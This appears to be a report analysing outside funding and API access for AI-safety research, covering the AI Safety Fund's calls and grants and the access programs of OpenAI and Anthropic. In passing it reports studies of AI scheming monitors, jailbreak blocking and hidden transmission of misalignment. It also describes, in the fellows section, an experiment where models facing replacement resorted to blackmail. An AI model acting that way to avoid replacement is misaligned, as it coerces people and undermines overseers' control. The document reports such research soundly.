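Nemesys has also evaluated a model from Amazon, which joined the Forum in 2024. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Nemesys gave the model 120 biology prompts, and three experts scored each response without knowing its source. The model answered 78 of the prompts directly, including 44 that experts had marked as ones it should definitely refuse. This unflattering result appeared in a public paper about Amazon's safety testing, so a firm that works closely with developers can evidently still report bad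 news about their models. But such a firm also has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with companies that may hire it again, which is less of a concern for a professor with a permanent post.

### The three calls of late 2024

The second round was open to academic labs, nonprofits, independent researchers and "mission-driven" companies. Meridian Prime's requests for proposals on biosecurity (*RFP*, 2024) and cybersecurity (*RFP*, 2024) opened on the same day, and a third, on AI agents and synthetic media (*RFP*, 2024), followed a month later.

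| Call | Open | Maximum budget | Required focus | Examples of topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | November 18, 2024 to January 20, 2025 | $600,000 | Frontier AI models, their applications or relevant tools | Help with evading oversight; AI combined with biological design tools; removing hazardous knowledge from a model |
| Cybersecurity | November 18, 2024 to January 20, 2025 | $600,000 | Frontier AI models and their deployed versions | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities; uplift studies; phishing; forecasts of AI's effect on cyberattacks |
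| AI agents and synthetic media | December 16, 2024 to January 31, 2025 | $500,000 | Frontier AI models and their deployed versions | Identity systems for agents; scalable oversight; unexpected behavior; watermarks |

No project could last longer than a year. Meridian expected to fund eight to ten projects in total across biosecurity and cybersecurity, at $350,000 to $600,000 each. It presented its topics as examples and welcomed other ideas within each field.

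In cybersecurity, Meridian requested uplift studies whose participants had realistic backgrounds and skills, with comparison groups that would let researchers tell whether AI helped more than ordinary software, internet access or coaching from an expert. Such a study needs many participants and is expensive, so a university could hardly pay for one with $1,000 of API credits.

All three calls linked to the Forum's definition of a frontier model, so an association of developers defined what grantees could study. To qualify, a general-purpose model has to outperform every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. A model released in January 2025 would therefore stop qualifying once a better model had been widely deployed for a year, possibly while a grantee was still testing it.

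The biosecurity call had looser wording that allowed for research on biological design tools. These are specialized programs that help scientists design proteins or other molecules, and most are not general-purpose models. But under Meridian's "relevance" scoring criterion, a biosecurity proposal still had to apply directly to frontier models and their deployment in biology. A proposal to study a protein design tool on its own could therefore have been eligible but scored badly.

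Meridian also recommended reading for many of the topics. The biosecurity and agent calls list 15 different works between them, four of them from the companies that paid for the fund. Both calls list Anthropic's paper on scalable oversight. The biosecurity call also lists OpenAI's experiment on whether its models help people plan biological threats, and the agent call lists OpenAI's paper on governing AI agents. The fourth work is AutoGen, Microsoft's software for building groups of cooperating agents. Meridian listed it under oversight, although it is mainly a tool for building applications. The cybersecurity call has no reading list.

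The other 11 works on the lists came from universities, policy institutes and independent groups. But applicants had to explain how their project related to existing research, and those who read the recommended papers would probably have framed their proposals partly in the developers' terms.

### Conditions and timing

Meridian scored proposals on eight criteria: relevance, practical impact, feasibility, plans for feedback from other researchers, the team's qualifications, ethics, diversity and openness. It did not publish their weights. It considered each team's record in AI safety and the relevant field. Newcomers could apply if their project was especially promising and well defined, preferably with a named expert as an adviser. OpenAI's Fast Grants had been more open to newcomers.

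Grantees were supposed to release their results under open-source licenses where possible. Applicants who wanted to limit access had to explain what harm or loss of privacy open release might cause. This exception matters because a detailed list of questions about making weapons could help people trying to make them. Both benchmarks from the first round needed some limits on access.

Applicants also had to confirm in advance that they could sign the fund's grant agreement if they won. OpenAI, by contrast, had been willing to negotiate. Meridian's rule probably saved time after selection, but it meant that a university's lawyers had to review the contract before the university knew whether it would get a grant. They might have objected to a clause about publication or liability, and a small office might not have had time to review the contract at all.

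The deadlines made this harder. Applicants had nine weeks to apply for biosecurity or cybersecurity grants, but about six and a half for AI agent grants, over the winter holidays. News of a call also takes time to reach individual researchers. At the University of California, Santa Cruz, the office that handles foundation money sent out the first two calls on December 4, according to UCSC (2024). By then 16 of the 63 days had passed, and Meridian had stopped taking questions nine days earlier. Researchers there also had to submit an intake form and meet the university's own deadlines. A specialist organization that had been following the fund had an advantage over them.

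### Research the rules left out

The fund sought technical projects that directly apply to frontier models, which most clearly excluded theoretical work. For example, working out the mathematical conditions under which an AI agent would let people switch it off is safety research, but it need not involve a frontier model. OpenAI's Fast Grants had no such requirement.

The one-year limit also ruled out much long-term work. A doctoral student usually needs several years to finish a thesis, and a university can't easily hire a good postdoctoral researcher for 12 months. Nor could grantees run studies that follow the same users or systems for more than a year. A grantee could have split a longer project into parts and applied again, but would have had no guarantee of a second grant or even a second call for proposals.

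Researchers could not use the fund to study models before release either. The first-round announcement explicitly limited funding to research on deployed versions, and the cybersecurity and agent calls kept similar wording. As a result, outside researchers designed tests and tried them on products already on sale, and developers then applied the tests privately to their next models. The researchers' work could affect a release decision, but they could not check how the company used it.

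Interpretability research was harder to fit within the fund's scope than evaluation. Much of it uses small open-weight models because they are cheap to run and easier to analyze, and few of them would meet the Forum's definition. A large open-weight model might, and the biosecurity call invited work on making such models resistant to tampering, but the team would have needed enough hardware to run one.

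The calls also gave little space to fairness and privacy. These appear as research topics only in the part on synthetic media, where Meridian wanted tests of watermarks and similar techniques. Discrimination in hiring software, for example, was outside all three fields.

These limits are not unusual for a small fund, and spreading $10 million over every safety topic would have produced very little on any of them. But the limits all favored work that developers could soon use. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are also among the dangers that developers' safety policies require them to test for, as Amazon's review of Nova Premier illustrates.

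### The December 2025 awards

The Frontier Model Forum announced 11 grantees on December 11, 2025, more than ten months after the last deadline. It had received over 100 proposals, so it funded fewer than 11 percent, compared with under 2 percent for the Fast Grants. The awards totaled more than $5 million, an average of roughly $455,000 each. The topics below are based on the project titles because the Forum did not say which call each project had answered.

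| Grantee | Type | Topic | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Institute of Technology | University | Biosecurity | Detecting protein-based biological threats with AI |
| Morgan State University | University | Cybersecurity | Comparing people's performance with and without AI tools |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | University | Cybersecurity | Risks from agents that can operate a computer |
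| University of Toronto | University | AI agents | How sanctions regulate groups of AI agents |
| Apollo Research | Research organization | AI agents | Monitors that detect scheming |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Research organization | AI agents | Oversight of networks of agents |
| FAR.AI | Research organization | General robustness | The gap between safety measures and attackers |
| FutureHouse | Research organization | Biosecurity, probably | Benchmarks for AI-designed experiments |
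| SecureBio | Research organization | Biosecurity, probably | Tests of agents on tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| Faculty AI | Company | Biosecurity | Automated red teaming |
| Nemesys Insights | Company | Cybersecurity | A benchmark and human uplift study for ICS, probably industrial control systems |

Four of the 11 grantees are universities, a much smaller share than in the Superalignment program, where 13 of the 14 known payments went to academic institutions. If each grantee received the average, universities got about $1.8 million of the $5 million. The fund had never promised to favor universities, and its short, product-focused projects were probably a better fit for research organizations with full-time engineers than for professors with teaching duties and doctoral students.

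Of the 11 awards, four are on biosecurity, three on cybersecurity, three on AI agents and one on more general robustness. None of the titles is about synthetic media. Meridian had hoped for eight to ten projects in biosecurity and cybersecurity together and, judging by the titles, seven or eight were funded. The reviewers may have found too few good proposals in these fields, or the fund may have moved some of the money to agents.

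The university projects match the calls closely. Morgan State's comparison of people with and without AI tools is the kind of uplift study Meridian requested in cybersecurity. The Illinois project, on agents that can use a computer as a person would, fits the request for realistic tests of AI's ability to attack systems. The Toronto project is further from ordinary product testing. It studies how punishment for breaking rules might emerge and work among AI agents, a question with roots in economics and law, so the calls left some room for more basic research.

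Apollo Research's grant also fits the limits on access. Apollo proposed black-box monitors to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its users would not approve of. Because the monitors are black-box, the work can be done on commercial models, and a company could add such a monitor to an existing product. The fund already knew of Apollo because Meridian had put Apollo's paper on deceptive models on the biosecurity reading list.

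SecureBio and Nemesys, the two identifiable first-round grantees, both won again, so at least two of the 11 places went to teams the fund already knew, though a good record is a sensible reason to fund a team twice. SecureBio was probably continuing its existing plans. Its paper *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes ABC-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can carry out practical steps in assembling viral DNA. The benchmark resembles the project in the second grant, though SecureBio does not name a funder. The team tested part of it in a laboratory in June 2025, six months before the Forum announced the awards, so if the grant supported this line of work, it paid for something already well under way. SecureBio reports that major developers use ABC-Bench before releasing models, as they do the virology test.

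Nemesys, on the other hand, moved from bacterial weapons to what appears to be the security of industrial equipment. This could be a small case of steering, since the cybersecurity call offered money for this kind of benchmark and uplift study. But Nemesys is a threat analysis company and may have worked on industrial systems before, and the title of one grant isn't enough to tell.

### How independent the fund was

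In each of the three calls, Meridian said that the fund was independent of its funders and that critical views of them "will not preclude research proposals from being awarded funds." Without that promise, an academic who had publicly criticized OpenAI might not have applied.

However, a funder can influence research without rejecting critics. The donors had already chosen evaluations and red teaming as the fund's focus, and company experts were to sit on its advisory committee. Even a harsh critic of a company would have to study frontier models, within a year, on a topic that fit the call. The promise also covered only decisions about awards, not a grantee's access to a model after publishing an embarrassing result.

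The record of funded work is mildly encouraging about the fund's independence. The virology results gave developers a reason to adopt safeguards that cost money and irritate legitimate users, and a company interested only in sales would be unlikely to commission such research. But the developers that paid for the fund had already said publicly that AI might help people make biological weapons, so the results supported their stated position. A grant to study something the donors would rather not discuss, such as whether they keep their safety promises, would be a better test of independence. None of the 11 titles appears to describe such research.

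Meridian also made eligibility subject to a conflict-of-interest policy. The calls link to the policy and the grant agreement but do not summarize either. They do not specify, for example, whether a professor who consults for Anthropic could apply, whether a reviewer employed by Google had to withdraw from reviewing a former colleague's proposal, or whether grantees had to show papers to the fund before publishing them.

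It is not clear who chose the second-round winners. Meridian's calls refer to "grant evaluators" without naming them. The biosecurity and cybersecurity documents contain a footer, apparently left in by mistake, from draft terms of reference for a technical review in May 2024, so Meridian had probably planned some kind of expert assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's announcement of the awards mentioned only a "rigorous review process."

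It is unclear who chose the winners, because the AI Safety Fund changed managers after applications closed. In June 2025, about five months after the deadline, Meridian announced that it was winding down, and the Forum took over. A notice on the fund's old home page, which survives on an anonymous copy of the site, told applicants that the Forum would announce the results of the recent grant cycle. Meridian's evaluators may already have picked the winners by then. It is equally possible that they had only ranked the proposals, or that the Forum ran much of the review itself over the following six months.

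The same notice recommended the Forum for its "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to match research funding to new safety concerns. An early version of the Forum's page on the fund had instead stressed that Meridian administered it independently.

The Forum is legally a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business associations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* states that member companies' fees pay for the Forum, that an operating board of their representatives oversees it, and that it does not lobby. Four of the fund's donors now belong to the association that manages the fund. The formal separation between the fund and its donors is therefore weaker than it was under Meridian, and much weaker than in a fund where a government body runs the selection. Forum staff may well still judge proposals fairly, and their contacts could help grantees find out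 what developers need.

### The remaining money

The second round left at most about half of the original $10 million, if "over $10 million" and "more than $5 million" are close to the true figures. The remainder must be smaller, because the fund had already paid for the first round and presumably for Meridian's administration. The Forum has not published either amount.

It plans to spend the rest on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's page on the fund listed no news after the December 2025 awards when last available in August 2026. The page had invited researchers to register for future rounds while Meridian was in charge, but that invitation is gone. The Forum may not have prepared its next call yet, or it may intend to approach particular teams, as the fund did in its first round. If it chooses the bottlenecks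 and invites people to work on them, academics who think other problems are urgent will have little chance to propose them.

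## OpenAI's Researcher Access Program

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives outside researchers up to $1,000 of API credits to study the company's products. The smallest Superalignment research grant was $100,000, but those grants have ended. In July 2026, R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* still listed the Researcher Access Program, and OpenAI's own portal was taking applications in August. In September, *OpenAI for Startups*, a page in a third-party directory of discounts, reported that the "Researcher Access" route was no longer offered, though this may apply only to startups.

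### From application to expiry

According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must belong to a university, another research organization or a nonprofit that does research, in a country where the API is available. OpenAI particularly encourages early-stage researchers and people with little money or institutional support.

1. The researcher opens an account on SurveyMonkey Apply, an outside platform, and describes the research question and how the project would use OpenAI's products.
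2. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December. It judges whether the proposal fits the program's research priorities, and checks that the applicant and institution are genuine.
3. Successful applicants wait for their credits. The portal promises them within four weeks of the decision, but OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* says four to six.
4. The researcher has 12 months to spend the credits on any of OpenAI's publicly available models.
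5. Unspent credits then expire, and OpenAI does not extend or reinstate them. Anyone who needs more must apply again and can describe their progress so far.

Someone who applies in early July has to wait for the September review and may not receive credits until mid-November, which is too slow for many master's projects.

Researchers who change universities cannot take their credits with them, because OpenAI ties the award to the account and institution in the approved application. The rule may help prevent fraud, but it is hardest on the early-stage researchers OpenAI says it wants to help. A doctoral student who finishes in June and starts a postdoc elsewhere in September has to apply again and wait for the next review.

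An award also doesn't raise an account's rate limits, which cap how much it can use the API in a given period. Researchers on the free tier must register a payment card before they can qualify for higher limits. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, since October 2026 organizations have moved to higher tiers automatically as they buy more credit. A group that relies on free credits may therefore have to request an increase.

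### Three lists of research topics

In mid-2026, OpenAI's websites had three different lists of research areas: one in its *Sharing & publication policy*, one on the application portal, and one on the page that sent applicants to the portal. The policy's list appears to be the oldest, since the policy still included suggested wording for authors who write with GPT-3, a model from 2020.

| Area of interest | Publication policy | Application portal | Program page |
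|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness and representation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse potential | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretability and transparency | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robustness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interdisciplinary research | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model exploration | Yes | No | No |
| Societal impact | No | Yes | Yes |
| Economic impacts | No | No | Yes |
| Human-AI interaction | No | No | Yes |
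| Generalization and transfer learning | No | No | Yes |
| Multimodal measurements (images, audio and video) | No | No | Yes |

Only alignment, fairness and misuse appear on all three lists. Under fairness, OpenAI wants to know how to set standards for language models and help the models meet them in real use. Under misuse, it wants to know how people could abuse the API and how red teaming could help developers release such technology responsibly.

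The program page has a shorter alignment entry than the other two lists. Those lists include the questions of what objective, if any, a model is pursuing and how to bring that objective closer to human preferences, but the program page has only the second. It also leaves out interpretability and robustness, two common topics in technical safety research, and adds others such as interface design and using models to scale up economic research. An interpretability researcher who read only the program page could conclude that OpenAI was not interested in the topic, although the portal lists it. These omissions probably matter less than they seem to, because OpenAI welcomes proposals on other questions.

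The credits have covered a wider range of subjects than the Superalignment Fast Grants. Every list of subjects for the credits includes fairness, and two include effects on society, while the Fast Grants call for proposals did not mention bias. A sociologist studying how chatbots describe different ethnic groups would have had a poor chance of a Fast Grant but fits the credit program well. None of the lists mentions scalable oversight or weak-to-strong generalization, although both could fit under alignment. The generalization entry on the program page is mostly about how well models handle new tasks and less common languages.

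The credits can be spent only on what OpenAI sells, so they restrict research methods more than a Fast Grant, which could pay for hardware to run an open-weight model. The portal includes the question of how models work "mechanistically," but API users cannot see the internal activations that would help answer it. With GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, they also can't get log probabilities. These show the probability the model assigned to each piece of text, and researchers use them to measure its confidence. Users can't set the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary.

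OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped admitting organizations that had never used the service in May 2026, and in January 2027 it will stop existing customers from training new models. Researchers who are new to the service therefore cannot use their credits to repeat the weak-to-strong experiment on OpenAI's models.

### Conditions on publication and use

OpenAI's publication policy does not require researchers to submit drafts, give notice or acknowledge the credits. In 2024 OpenAI invited authors to tell it about forthcoming papers, though this was "not required," and the current policy omits that invitation. These terms are lighter than those of sponsored research, but they make the program's results hard to trace, since a paper that used $800 of free credits need not mention them.

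The policy requires people who post a model's output on social media to attach their own name or their company's and make clear that AI produced it. People who write books or stories partly with the API must explain what the AI contributed. They and anyone who posts output online must also follow OpenAI's content rules. A researcher who posts an example of harmful output could break those rules, even though OpenAI welcomes papers about its models' weaknesses.

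OpenAI asks researchers who find a safety or security problem to report it immediately through its vulnerability disclosure program. It does not specify how long they should then wait before publishing. It also reserves the right to take "appropriate actions to protect our users" when a publication concerns security or misuse. This most likely means fixing the problem, but the wording is broad enough that researchers may worry about losing the account they need for their next experiment.

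Researchers with credits must follow all of OpenAI's usage policy, even if they study misuse. OpenAI summarizes the policy as a duty to obey the law and not use the service to harm anyone. It offers its specially trained cybersecurity models only to defenders it has approved through a separate program, Daybreak.

OpenAI's monitoring can also interfere with research on AI agents. The company checks some of GPT-6 Astra's agent work for signs of misalignment, and these checks can stop a conversation for review. If a researcher deliberately creates situations in which an agent might misbehave, the monitor could interrupt the runs that matter most, and the remaining runs would make the agent look safer than it is.

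OpenAI accepts appeals against warnings and suspensions through its help center, but its instructions give no deadline for a decision and do not mention a reviewer who specializes in research. An appeal would presumably not delay the credits' expiry date. Some researchers have instead proposed a safe harbor, a developer's promise not to suspend or sue people who test its models in good faith.

### What $1,000 buys

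OpenAI charges by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. It charges less for the tokens a researcher sends than for those the model produces.

Suppose a group wants to know how often a model gives dangerous advice. It writes 1,000 prompts and collects five answers to each, because a model may refuse once and comply the next time. At 2,000 tokens each, the 5,000 answers total 10 million output tokens.

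OpenAI launched its newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* gives its price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Luna, a small model, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI.

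| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of 10 million | Complete runs for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 | $400 | 2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 | $100 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $5 | 200 |

Prompts of 500 tokens each would add only $20 to the cost of the 5,000 calls on Astra and 25 cents on Luna. Batch processing, in which the researcher submits many prompts together and waits for the results, halves the price of OpenAI's models, according to PE Collective's *OpenAI API Pricing* (2026). If the discount applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, the credits would pay for four runs.

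However, many models also write out reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI charges for it as output. Users could not switch the reasoning off entirely on GPT-6 Astra. If that model used another 3,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, a single run would produce 25 million output tokens and use up the whole $1,000.

The credits are therefore enough for a modest study of a flagship's answers to single questions. In two runs, a group could compare the original prompts with misspelled versions, which is the sort of robustness question on OpenAI's portal. With 1,000 independent prompts, the margin of error on a refusal rate near 50 percent is about three percentage points, so the group could detect a fairly large effect. On the smaller Luna, it could try dozens of wordings, languages and instructions. But a small model may refuse different requests from the flagship, and dangerous capabilities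 would most likely appear first in the flagship.

Agent research is much harder to afford. Suppose each attempt at a long task uses 2 million input tokens, because the agent repeatedly rereads its earlier work, and 200,000 output tokens. On GPT-6.2 Astra, each attempt would cost $24, and three attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $7,200. Even if all the input qualified for the discounted rate on text the model has recently processed, the total would still be $2,640. The group would have to use a cheaper model or run fewer tasks, which makes rare failures easy to miss.

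OpenAI can afford to be more generous. Since October 28, 2026, eligible ChatGPT Pro and Business subscribers have been able to claim up to $500 of API credits a month. Over a year that could come to $6,000, six times the maximum research award.

### The withdrawal of Codex

In March 2023 OpenAI used the program to respond to a dispute over Codex, a model that many academics had relied on. Codex was a version of GPT-3 trained further on billions of lines of public computer code. OpenAI had offered it free in a test phase since 2021 and had encouraged outsiders to study it. In *A Research Agenda for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Code Generation Models*, Manning, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) invited external researchers to join the company in studying how Codex would affect jobs, firms and society.

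Researchers used Codex for much more than programming. Its most capable version, code-davinci-002, was also good at ordinary language tasks and at learning from a few examples in a prompt. Researchers often used it to study prompting, or how to word a request to get better answers.

On Monday, March 20, 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut Codex down that Thursday. jkronand (2023), a Twitter user who was preparing a tutorial on prompting methods for school math problems, wrote that recent papers in the field had all used the Codex model code-davinci-002. The shutdown would make their results much harder to reproduce. It also left researchers with half-finished papers only three days to complete any work that relied on Codex.

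The number of papers the decision affected is uncertain. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* found 96 computer science preprints with "Codex" in their abstracts, and considered this an undercount. *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023) put the number at 100 or more, based on a search of a computational linguistics archive, and found over 800 entries on Google Scholar. Some of these works may only have mentioned Codex, but even if half did, dozens of studies would have depended on a model that users could not download or keep.

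OpenAI recommended switching to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. This was reasonable advice for programmers, and The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) described the newer model as probably better at coding. But switching did not help someone checking a published result. If a prompting method raised Codex's score by ten points but did nothing for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the original paper might be wrong or the two models might differ, and the researcher would need Codex to find out which.

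OpenAI replied to the complaints by promising to keep Codex available through the Researcher Access Program. AI Snake Oil objected that the company alone would decide who counted as a researcher and had not said how long approval took or how many people it would accept. A scientist who wanted to check a rival's paper would have needed OpenAI's permission, and access would have lasted only "for a limited period of time."

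Some replies to jkronand were less sympathetic to the academics. One argued that anyone doing research should have used open-source models from the start, and another that companies can support a product only for so long. Anna Rogers, whose argument Willison (2023) summarized that April, proposed that reviewers should not require authors to compare their work with a model that is neither open nor reasonably reproducible. This would protect authors from having to use such a model, but researchers studying the safety of a commercial product would still need access to it.

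OpenAI kept its promise for a while. It was still running code-davinci-002 on June 2, when OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) recorded a 15-minute failure. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that the company announced in July that it would shut the model down on January 4, 2024. Researchers who obtained access therefore had about nine more months, which was enough time to finish a paper, but nobody would be able to use the model to check the results years later.

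### When OpenAI retires a model today

OpenAI now promises much longer notice before it retires a model, with at least six months for generally available models and three for specialized versions, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster shutdown. It can retire preview models with about two weeks' notice. Individual versions have also lasted longer than critics feared in 2023, when AI Snake Oil reported that OpenAI kept them for only three months. For example, OpenAI scheduled the March 2023 version of GPT-4 for retirement in March 2026.

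OpenAI does not always seem to meet its own six-month minimum for notice. On October 14, 2026, it announced that it would shut down its remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, three months later. A complaint on the OpenAI community forum described this as "without required notice." Both models had been generally available, so the minimum appears to apply, and OpenAI's retirement schedule gives no safety or compliance reason for the shorter period.

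The current Researcher Access Program has no equivalent of the Codex arrangement. In an older form, *Researcher Access Program Application*, OpenAI asked applicants which "models available for researchers, if any" they wanted. Today's credits cover only publicly available models, and OpenAI's retirement rules include no exception for research. Some customers may be able to keep using a retired model by paying for dedicated capacity through the sales team. OpenAI does not publish a price for this, but someone with a $1,000 award is unlikely to be able to afford it.

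Credits can also outlast the model a researcher planned to study. On June 11, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5 and o3 on December 11. An applicant approved in the June review might have received credits in late July, with a year to spend them but less than five months to use either model. After December 11, outside researchers will no longer be able to check o3's score on the Virology Capabilities Test through the standard API.

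## Research access at Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic's standard award for an outside safety researcher is $1,000 of API credits, the same as OpenAI's maximum. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic reserves these credits for safety and alignment research. Its most generous support is a fellowship in which its staff supervise outside researchers. Google's and Microsoft's academic programs cover much more of science, and safety is only one of their several interests.

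### Anthropic's access program since 2022

In 2022, before Claude was on sale, Anthropic gave it to a few researchers interested in safety or in AI's effects on society. By 2024, alignment researchers could apply for access by email. Anthropic asked for their institution and role, any LinkedIn, GitHub or Google Scholar profiles, links to their most relevant alignment research, and two or three sentences about their plans. It promised to contact them within a few business days. Applying took little effort, but newcomers had no alignment papers to link to, so Anthropic was probably choosing mostly people who already worked in the field.

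Since revising the program in July 2024, Anthropic has taken applications through a form and reviewed them on the first Monday of each month. Applicants therefore wait about five weeks at most for a review, while OpenAI reviews applications once a quarter. Anthropic suggests that anyone in a hurry buy credits in the meantime.

Anthropic has narrowed the range of topics eligible for free credits since 2022. It now gives them only for safety and alignment topics that it considers "high priority," and tells researchers in other fields to pay for their own. A sociologist studying how Claude changes office work might have qualified in 2022 but probably would not today.

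Anthropic does not list the high-priority topics on its program page. Applicants can guess them from the company's papers or the research directions it recommends to prospective fellows, and some may make their proposals resemble Anthropic's work. But few groups would redesign a project for $1,000, so the program seems more likely to select researchers already working on these topics than to change what researchers study.

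Anthropic also does not reply to applicants it turns down, so they cannot tell whether they were rejected because of their topic, their plan or the number of applicants. It receives thousands of applications a month, sometimes thousands in a week, and does not say how many awards it makes. If 2,000 people applied in a month and Anthropic accepted 5 percent of them, it would give away $100,000 of credits.

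The members of a research program share one account, so ten doctoral students splitting a standard award equally would have $100 each. Anthropic approves larger amounts in rare cases and will discuss changes if a program's needs grow.

The credits cover Anthropic's standard models but not unreleased or experimental ones. They also do not pay for fine-tuning, which customers can get only through Amazon's cloud service, so they cannot fund a weak-to-strong experiment on Claude.

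Credit recipients get no exemption from the usage policy, so Anthropic advises people who study jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) to apply to its bug bounty program instead. A bounty is more useful to someone who has found one serious jailbreak than to a group that wants to measure how often thousands of harmful requests succeed, because those requests could push the group's account over Anthropic's limit for violations.

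### Larger credits for science

Anthropic launched a separate program, AI for Science, in 2025 for researchers who use Claude as a tool, mainly in biology. The maximum award was probably $20,000 in credits for six months. University of British Columbia's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025) gave the maximum as $20,000 in credits, and Anthropic later described the award as up to $20,000 for a six-month period. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* reported $20,000 per month, which would have come to $120,000 over six months.

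In summer 2026, Anthropic invited proposals for up to 50 projects, each with up to $30,000 in credits, according to the technology news site DIGIT. That August, Anthropic announced in *Expanding support for scientists* that it was raising the limit to $50,000 per project and opening the program to more fields. It also offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted Claude subscriptions for a year.

A scientist can therefore receive 50 times the standard safety award, but Anthropic does not necessarily spend 50 times as much on science. Fifty projects at $30,000 would cost $1.5 million in credits, the same as 1,500 safety awards. Given the number of safety applications, Anthropic could have made that many awards within a year, or far fewer. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* gives the number of science projects so far only as "hundreds."

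The two groups also need different amounts of model use. A biologist may want Claude to work on one problem for months, while a safety researcher can learn something from a few thousand short answers. This explains only part of the difference in award size. The hypothetical agent study described earlier would cost $7,200 at OpenAI's prices, which is well within the science limit but far more than the usual safety award.

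Anthropic may also have commercial reasons to be generous to scientists. A laboratory that builds its methods around Claude may become a paying customer, whereas a safety researcher may publish an embarrassing paper about the model. The program's rules let Anthropic use winners' names and photographs in advertising worldwide, with no time limit. Winners must take part in surveys and interviews, which Anthropic may analyze and publish in anonymized form. Anthropic lists no such duties for safety researchers.

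A professor without contacts at Anthropic who wants to test Claude for deception can normally expect up to $1,000, while a colleague who wants Claude's help with protein design can ask for up to $50,000. The professor might qualify for science credits with a different project, such as having Claude write and run interpretability experiments on an open-weight model. Anthropic has listed computer science among the eligible fields, and any researcher may now apply.

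Anthropic screens scientists' proposals for biological risks and restricts biologists and chemists to its Opus models, because its Fable models block professional biology questions. It is working with the US government to give life scientists access to its Mythos models and has enrolled the first participants. Safety researchers who need an exemption still have to know someone at the company.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

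Fellows work on safety for four months with a mentor from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 fellows in its first round and has taken more than 200 since early 2025. It does not require a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning, and fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity.

Mentors pitch ideas to the fellows, who choose one and develop it with the mentor's help. Anthropic requires the research to fit its priorities, which include scalable oversight, interpretability, security and model welfare (whether AI systems have interests that people should consider). This gives the company more control than a call for proposals does, because grant applicants start with their own ideas.

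Each fellow receives a stipend and about $15,000 a month for computing. The computing money comes to roughly $60,000 over the four months, which is 60 times the standard $1,000 credit award, not counting the stipend or the mentor's time. At the current rate, 200 fellows would use about $12 million of computing, so the credit awards are a poor guide to how much Anthropic spends on safety research outside its own staff.

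Fellows mostly use open models and public APIs, according to a posting by Anthropic for the cohorts that began in May and July 2026. They get Anthropic's advice without routine access to its internal systems. This still leaves room for varied research:

- One group put 16 leading models in charge of email at simulated companies. When the models faced replacement or a conflict over goals, some from several developers resorted to harmful behavior, including blackmail.
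- Another group studied subliminal learning. A model that liked owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers also came to like owls. Misaligned behavior could spread in the same way, even after the researchers filtered the data, but only if both models had started from the same base model.
- Interpretability fellows developed and released software that partly traces the internal steps by which a model reaches an answer.
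- One fellow found a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic made this a key part of the safeguards it uses for models that might help people make weapons.

The email study's results were unwelcome to the industry, so fellows can evidently publish unfavorable findings about commercial models. The jailbreak method is an example of how directly Anthropic can benefit from a fellow's work.

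Anthropic expects fellows to aim for a public output such as a paper, but does not specify in its announcement who owns the intellectual property. Over 65 percent of fellows have published work from the fellowship. In the earlier posting, Anthropic reported that over 80 percent had produced papers. The published share may be lower because fellows in the newer cohorts have not finished, or because Anthropic counted unpublished drafts in the earlier figure.

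More than 35 percent of past fellows later joined Anthropic full-time, or about 70 people if that share applies to all 200, so the program is also a way to recruit. It can take promising researchers out of universities, although some would have gone into industry anyway. Anthropic says it has helped many other fellows do safety work elsewhere.

Not all Anthropic fellows work mainly on safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks for the January 2027 cohort in machine learning system performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy, alongside safety and security. Some of this research may do more to make models faster or more capable than to make them safer.

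### Google's credits and awards

Google's Gemini Academic Program was still open in October 2026. Faculty, staff and doctoral students in supported countries can apply, and Google reviews applications monthly. Google does not publish a maximum award, so applicants cannot tell how expensive an experiment to plan.

Google also offers higher rate limits, which OpenAI's research credits do not include. A study with 100,000 calls would take about 28 hours at 60 calls a minute, but less than three hours at 600.

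Google's program has five areas of interest: evaluations, scientific discovery, robotics and other kinds of interaction, new agent capabilities, and work that combines text with images or sound. Google mentions safety only under evaluations, alongside factuality, instruction following, reasoning and planning. Most of the list concerns making models more useful, but safety researchers can fit in fairly easily. Diyi Yang, one of the two researchers Google features, has tested whether pop-up windows distract Gemini when it does tasks on a computer.

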